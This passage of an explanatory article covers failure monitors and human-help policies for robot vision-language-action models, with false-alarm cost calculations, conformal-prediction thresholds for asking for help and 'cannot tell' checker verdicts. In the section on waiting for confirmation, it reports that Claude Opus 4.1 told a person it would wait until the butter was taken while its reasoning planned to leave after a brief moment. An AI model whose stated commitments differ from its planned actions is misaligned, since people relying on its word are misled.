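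Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a monitor on the part of each failed run before the failure began, since the later part shows only what failure looks like after it has happened. They scored early detection from 0 to 100, with random alarms expected to score about 20 or less. On simulated tasks that required a new skill, their monitor scored 39.0 and the best version of SAFE scored 30.1. On a new task with a real robot, the two monitors scored 25.8 and 25.1, only slightly better than random alarms. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues added LIBERO-Occ's occluded scenes to their training data to get enough failures, but they don't report results for those scenes separately.

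### What a false alarm costs

The value of a "fail" verdict depends on what the robot does next and on how often the robot's actions fail. In the central example, a "fail" verdict is right 77% of the time. If the robot improves until only 5% of its actions fail, the same checker's "fail" verdicts will be right 30% of the time.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when alarms are worth acting on. They assumed that an alarm makes the robot stop, reset the scene and start again, and that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful runs. For OpenVLA-OFT, about 14 of every 100 runs failed. Stopping all 14 immediately would save as much time as 3.1 resets take. Each false alarm uses up the time of about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The time saved therefore covers only two or three false alarms among the 86 successful runs. Across both models they tested, the break-even false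 alarm rate was between 2.0% and 3.3% of successful runs.

Real monitors raised far too many false alarms. One that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. With that delay, false alarms were tolerable in at most 1.0% of successful runs, but the monitor raised them in 7.3%. A monitor modelled on SAFE was tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate but had a rate of 26.5% on held-out tasks.

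Alarms can also arrive after the robot has lost its chance to recover. The researchers restarted the simulator from many saved moments in each failed run. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures had a moment from which carrying on would have worked at least half the time. The number rose to 33 with a scripted recovery in which the arm paused, opened its gripper if it was closed, and backed away. In those 33 failures, the last recoverable moment typically came at step 64, long before the progress monitor's average alarm.

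These limits apply to failures that only waste time, and the simulation didn't include harmful ones such as spilling hot coffee or breaking glass. If each failure also did damage equivalent to five resets, and an alarm always prevented that damage, then by the same calculation a detector that caught every failure could raise false alarms in about 40% of successful runs and still be worth using. The failure rate also matters. When the researchers weakened the robot's model until 34% of runs failed, the SAFE-style monitor did save time in some tests.

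False alarms also do less harm when the response to them is less disruptive. When an alarm triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the monitors' net cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, though none was clearly better than ignoring the alarms when the robot was working normally. A sensible first response for the table-clearing robot is to pause and look again, which takes seconds.

Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement, so that the robot can respond to the likely cause. But on a new task with the real robot, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always predicting the most common type.

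### Waiting for a person to confirm a pick-up

The language models that Sharrock and colleagues tested waited for a person to confirm that they had taken the butter in only 3 of 30 attempts. Three human operators with the same tools succeeded in 67% of theirs, so one of them probably left too early. It seems easy even for people to forget to wait for an answer.

The researchers describe a successful run in which Claude Opus 4.1 told the person that it would leave once they had taken the butter, and then called the tool for waiting. But in its written reasoning, it planned to "wait a brief moment and then head to the dock", without checking that the person had taken the butter. The robot might therefore have left before a slower person could take it.

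A builder can have the software handle this instead of the model, by refusing the command to return to the dock until a confirmation arrives and sending a reminder if none has come after two minutes. A scale in the tray would be a useful second check, because people forget to reply and sometimes confirm before they have picked anything up. If the message and the scale disagree, the robot should ask again.

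### Asking for help only when unsure

A robot that asks about everything is no use, so the builder has to decide how unsure it must be before it asks. Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed a method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), for planners that choose between a few possible next steps. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases:

1. Collect past situations and have people label the correct next step in each, say 99 situations.
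2. Have the language model give a probability to every candidate step, and record the probability it gave to the correct one.
3. For a target success rate of 90%, take the tenth-lowest of these 99 probabilities as the threshold.
4. In a new situation, keep every candidate at or above the threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.25. If the planner gives 0.85 to "clear the cup" and 0.10 to "leave it", only the first is above the threshold, so the robot clears the cup. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.35, both are above it and the robot asks. For tasks with several decisions, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, because ten decisions that are each correct 90% of the time are all correct only 35% of the time.

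The method guarantees that the correct step will be among those kept at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. This becomes a success rate for the robot only if the correct step is among the candidates, the person chooses it, the robot can carry it out, and the description of the scene is right. If the description leaves out a cup behind the box, the planner may give "drive to the next table" a probability of 0.95, and the robot won't ask anyone for help.

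The 90% is also an average over all situations. The robot could be right 98% of the time at tidy tables and 60% at crowded ones, and still meet the target if most tables are tidy.

For a robot with cameras, the most important assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new situations must come from the same source as the 99 old ones. If somebody knocks the camera, the model receives images unlike those used to set the threshold, and it may give high probabilities to wrong steps. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the method includes no warning for the operator.

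Later work applies the same statistics to other kinds of checks. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, by Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, separates doubt about what the image shows from doubt about the plan, so that a robot can look again when the image is the problem. SAFE's evaluation uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms but not missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues limit both at once, and their method gives no threshold if the monitor isn't good enough to meet both limits. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target.

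In their experiments, the guarantees weakened when the tasks changed. On familiar tasks, both limits held whenever the method supplied a threshold. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of the experiments where it supplied one. An older calibration method, which always supplies a threshold, met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. The experiments did not test a camera shift separately, so its effect on such limits is still unmeasured. A builder should recalibrate after any change to the camera, using new labelled situations collected from the new position.

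Every question takes time from the robot and from a person. Suppose the table-clearing robot makes 60 decisions an hour, asks a question on 40% of them and waits 20 seconds for each answer. It then stands still for 8 minutes of every hour. A person looking after ten such robots gets a question every 15 seconds but needs 20 seconds to answer each one, so the queue never clears.

People also answer less carefully when most questions turn out to be unnecessary. None of these studies measured operator fatigue, but if a tired operator answers 15% of the questions wrongly and the robot asks about 40% of its decisions, the guaranteed 90% can fall to 84%. An auditor can measure the effect of fatigue by mixing in questions with known answers and comparing the error rate at the start and end of a shift. Setting a lower target for harmless decisions and a higher one for those that could hurt somebody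 would reduce the number of questions without adding much risk.

### Letting the checker answer "cannot tell"

A checker can also have an answer like the "null" that Azran and colleagues' software accepts when an image doesn't show enough to tell. In the earlier example, the gripper hid the cup in 10% of the successes and 15% of the failures, and the checker passed all of those images. Suppose it answers "cannot tell" for them instead:

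| Checker's verdict | Actions that succeeded | Actions that failed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 56 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Cannot tell | 7 | 4.5 | 61% |
| Fail | 7 | 24 | 23% |

A single pass now gives 97% confidence, almost as much as two independent checks, but 11 or 12 of every 100 actions remain unresolved. The robot can take a new view of those first and ask a person only if that doesn't resolve them.

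*RoboGaze* gives its models 30 labels they can attach to a stretch of video, three of which mean that the frames aren't enough to tell whether anything went wrong.

Offering "cannot tell" as an answer doesn't ensure that a model uses it well. A builder should test the checker on images that clearly show the result and on others in which something completely hides it. If the checker answers "cannot tell" for 30% of the clear images, it will waste the operator's time. If it answers "pass" for most of the hidden ones, the software should override it, for example by rejecting any verdict based on a frame in which the gripper covers the tray.
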